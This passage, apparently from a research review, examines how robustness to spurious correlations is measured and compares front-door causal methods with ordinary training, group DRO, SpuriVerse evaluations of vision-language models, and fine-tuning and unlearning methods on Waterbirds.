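- **Bias-conflicting accuracy** covers only images whose background goes against the usual pairing. If the test set has equal numbers of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, it is 72.5%.

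Averages from different papers may not be comparable. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the 5,794 test images have a different balance of groups from the training images. A plain average over the test set can therefore differ a lot from one weighted by each group's share of the training images.

Worst-group accuracy is the most common of these measures, but it can rise just because a network gets better at recognising birds in general. It also depends on how often the network predicts "waterbird", since waterbirds are the rarer class. Comparing accuracy on the same class across backgrounds is more informative. Accuracy falls 36 points for waterbirds when the background changes from water to land, and 14 points for landbirds when it changes from land to water. If a new method raised all four accuracies by the same amount, these gaps would not change.

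Small groups also make the measure noisy. With 600 test images in the worst group, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. And someone has to label the groups, so the measure can detect reliance only on features that the researchers thought of.

Another test uses data in which the correlation is reversed. If 95% of waterbirds appeared on land and 95% of landbirds on water, the hypothetical classifier's overall accuracy would fall from 97.4% to about 80%. In one version of the coloured digits, colour matches the label in most training images and contradicts it in the test images. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline methods did badly in the reversed domain but stayed accurate in the others. The gap shrank when another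 domain with a reversed correlation was available. A reversed test is therefore hard only if the training data contain no such domain.

The most direct test is to paste the same bird onto both kinds of background and count how often the network changes its answer. If the accuracies in the table came from pairs like this, the network would change its answer for at least 36% of waterbirds. Pasting may leave visible edges, so researchers should also replace one lake with another and check that the answers stay the same. *MVI-Bench* (2025) tests vision-language models in a similar way, by pairing normal images with misleading ones. According to the paper, its analysis of spurious correlations depends on these pairs and would need adapting for other datasets.

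A single benchmark is not enough to show that reliance on spurious correlations has fallen. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and that worst-group accuracies on the two were negatively correlated. The spread between methods was similar on both benchmarks, so the disagreement doesn't arise because one is too easy to tell the methods apart.

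### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Front-door modules add layers, a dictionary of features and sometimes thousands of extra predictions. The baseline should have as many parameters and use as much computing power as the model with the module. If a method averages 2,560 predictions per image, the baseline could average the same number over randomly cropped copies of the image.

Replacing the dictionary with random vectors tests whether its content matters. The random vectors should match the real ones in number and scale and stay frozen during training. The random dictionary tested with Causal Attention was not frozen, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the dictionary's content from the effect of capacity.

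Tuning budgets matter because the best of many runs scores well partly by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good and their test scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers run the baseline once and report the best of 20 runs for their own method, their method will appear about 1.9 points better on average.

Baselines also need to be well tuned. On waterbirds, Mao and colleagues' front-door method scored 77.9%, narrowly beating group DRO at 76.9%. That group DRO score equals the one Sagawa and colleagues reported with standard regularisation. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6%. Unlike group DRO, though, the front-door method used no group labels.

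Finally, researchers need a rule for choosing the final model without using the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much this rule can matter. The table gives the paper's average accuracies on the coloured digits for ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), with 20 random settings per method.

| Data used to choose the model | Ordinary training | IRM |
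|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when the researcher can use the test domain to choose settings, which someone deploying a classifier in a new place usually can't do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

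### Ordinary training was hard to beat

That table comes from a much larger experiment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight methods for generalising to new domains. They used seven image datasets, held out one domain at a time for testing, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. When they chose models using the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best alternative 67.2% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of their three rules for choosing models.

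They suspect that their baseline was strong because they used a larger network, varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. On PACS, a benchmark with four image styles, ordinary training scored 85.7%, while Li, Zhang and colleagues' front-door classifier scored 85.3%. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so their scores are hard to compare directly, but a better baseline might remove the front-door classifier's gain over ordinary training.

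One objection is that most of these datasets hardly test reliance on spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that only the coloured digits build in an explicit correlation between environments and labels, and that they are too simple to represent real photographs. Cartoons look different from photographs, for example, but the dataset doesn't pair animals with backgrounds that suggest the wrong label. The study is therefore stronger evidence about changes in style than about reversed correlations.

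Results on medical data are similar, even when researchers add the spurious correlation deliberately. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), the specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme and was reversed in the test data. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

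Some later methods do beat ordinary training. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) cite the large advantage of SWAD, which averages a network's weights from different points in training. They argue that methods enforcing invariance need many varied training domains and may discard information the network needs when there are only a few. Weight averaging requires no causal diagram, so its success doesn't support the causal methods.

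### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt tested another version of the claim that causal models generalise better. Models with all available features beat models restricted to likely causes of the target in all 16 of their tabular tasks. They classified the features using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as an effect. They tuned each learning method for 50 trials and chose models by their accuracy in the training domains.

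Restricting the features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy in new domains either. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy. Models with only the causal features had the smaller drop in just one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

A model limited to clearly causal features may fail because it has too little information, whether or not those features are stable, and this weakens the comparison. The researchers classified only five of the hospital dataset's 7,491 features as clearly causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the clearly causal features mostly predicted the majority label. The results for the wider "arguably causal" set partly answer this objection. That set included 1,445 features for the hospital task, and models using it never beat models using all the features.

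Misclassified features are also unlikely to explain the whole result. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

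They also tested IRM and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features.

Machlanski and colleagues add that a noisy measurement of a cause may predict worse than a precise measurement of something non-causal, and that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious feature. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. In their simulations, causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. They don't claim to have refuted the theory, but their results show that such shifts are uncommon in the tabular datasets researchers use as benchmarks.

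Neither of these large studies included a front-door method, so their results mainly give us less reason to expect that a method will improve accuracy just because it has a causal motivation.

### When a few labelled examples are available

Causal knowledge can help more when someone has a few labelled examples from the new domain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for linear regression. In its example, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of cancer should remain reliable predictors. One symptom will look different in the new population, and another might. Causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidate models, one using only the causes and the other adding the uncertain symptom.

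Their procedure trains every candidate on the large original dataset and uses the new examples to choose among them:

1. Train a model on half of the new examples, and discard candidates whose predictions differ too much from it. If none are left, use the new model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates using the other half, discard those too far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

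The first step guards against choosing a candidate that is much worse than retraining. The procedure can benefit from the best candidate if its expected squared error is lower than the others' by at least about ln(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of new examples. With 16 candidates and 100 examples, that is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may need a difference of about √(ln(k)/n), or 0.17.

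Kostin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. Even with only two candidates and unlimited original data, an algorithm can't reliably exploit a difference between the candidates that is below the threshold. Large changes between domains tend to produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the change is large. When the change is small, the list of candidates may give no advantage over ignoring causality.

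These theorems assume linear models, bounded data, a limited change in the features and a list of candidates supplied in advance, which photographs don't come with. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks, either because the available data don't reveal which features are invariant or because those features predict poorly.

### How vision-language models do on SpuriVerse

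The training data of large vision-language models is too varied for anyone to list all the correlations in it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images wrong. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one type of error, a model answers that it is raining because the image contains an umbrella, although the sun is shining.

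For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case if any of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the images with the feature. This left 124 correlations, each with its original question and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 questions. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 15 models they tested. "Ordinary" questions were chosen at random from the same sources.

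| Model | Original questions | Synthetic questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions, but this partly reflects how the questions were chosen. GPT-4o had answered every one of them wrongly, so its score is low by construction, and models that make similar mistakes will also score below chance. The 30-point filter adds to the selection because cases can pass it by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on both sets of ten images would show a gap that large about 13% of the time, and each case could pass on any of three models.

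*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) found that option B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, so always answering B would beat every model on the original questions. The paper shuffles the options and reports that its own method still beats the baselines.

Prompting helped somewhat. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, and not to rely on them, raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 25.0%. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the first prompt raised accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6%, while step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

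Fine-tuning on the synthetic questions had a larger effect. On correlations that were not in the training data, Llama 3.2 11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 35.2% to 78.4%. But their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Unless the researchers shuffled the options, the models may have learned to favour option B. That could explain part of both changes, but not all of the improvement, since always answering B would score well below 80%.

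These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. A broader survey, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), tested 194 public models from 16 families, including relatives of CLIP, which matches images with captions. It found that the size and curation of the training data were the more reliable predictors of robustness to spurious correlations.

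### Fine-tuning and unlearning without the front-door formula

If someone can name the spurious feature, there are more direct remedies than front-door adjustment. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) first run an object detector over the training images, then compare the model's accuracy on images with and without each detected object. CLIP, for instance, recognises a pacifier less often when there is no baby in the picture. A person then decides whether the object is a legitimate or spurious clue.

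The method fine-tunes only the layers that map images and text into a shared space. Its loss pulls together the representations of images that share both a class and a background, and pushes them away from those of other groups. A language version does the same with descriptions, so it doesn't need a background label for each image. On waterbirds, the researchers report worst-group accuracy 23 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for one version of CLIP and 32 points higher for another, with the same average accuracy.

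*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) presents PURGE, a method that trains a model to forget the association between an object and the objects or scenery that usually accompany it. Its most successful version sorts images by whether they contain the target object and whether they contain these cues. Images with the object but few of the cues go into a "retain" set, and images with the cues but no object go into a "forget" set. Training then preserves the answer "yes, the object is there" on the retain set and makes it less likely on the forget set.

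On the researchers' own test set, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6 7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5 9B. In a more direct test, they showed models pictures of an object's usual surroundings without the object. The original models wrongly reported the object in 56–65% of cases, compared with 12–23% for the three versions of PURGE.

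The original models were not fine-tuned on this kind of question, so part of the improvement may come from training on the task. The waterbirds experiment has a better control, CLIP fine-tuned on data derived from waterbirds without unlearning. This control reached 77.1% accuracy on the worst group, and the best version of PURGE reached 79.6%. Unlearning added only 2.5 points to worst-group accuracy but raised average accuracy from 81.3% to 90.9%.

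### Have front-door methods faced these competitors?

No front-door method seems to have been compared with these alternatives on equal terms. The baselines for PURGE don't include one. Yang, Nushi and colleagues cite the method of Mao and colleagues, but as a way to train image-only models, which is a different task from fine-tuning CLIP. Mao and colleagues did compare their method with group DRO, but they used the weaker score discussed above.

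The nearest substitute is to compare each method's Waterbirds results with the results the same paper reports for ordinary training. The figures in the two CLIP rows come from the PURGE paper.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with a strong penalty | 97.3% → 96.6% | 60.0% → 84.6% | 24.6 points |
| Mao and colleagues' front-door method | 97.3% → 96.8% | 52.0% → 77.9% | 25.9 points |
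| CLIP, fine-tuned against named features | 93.5% → 84.7% | 54.4% → 77.5% | 23.1 points |
| CLIP, best version of PURGE | 93.5% → 90.9% | 54.4% → 79.6% | 25.2 points |

The methods' gains differ by at most three points, although the methods work in very different ways and use different information about the background. Results for ordinary training alone vary by eight points between papers, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but it does show that a gain of about 25 points on waterbirds is possible without the front-door formula. In the third row, average accuracy falls by 8.8 points, which conflicts with the original claim that fine-tuning against named features leaves it unchanged.
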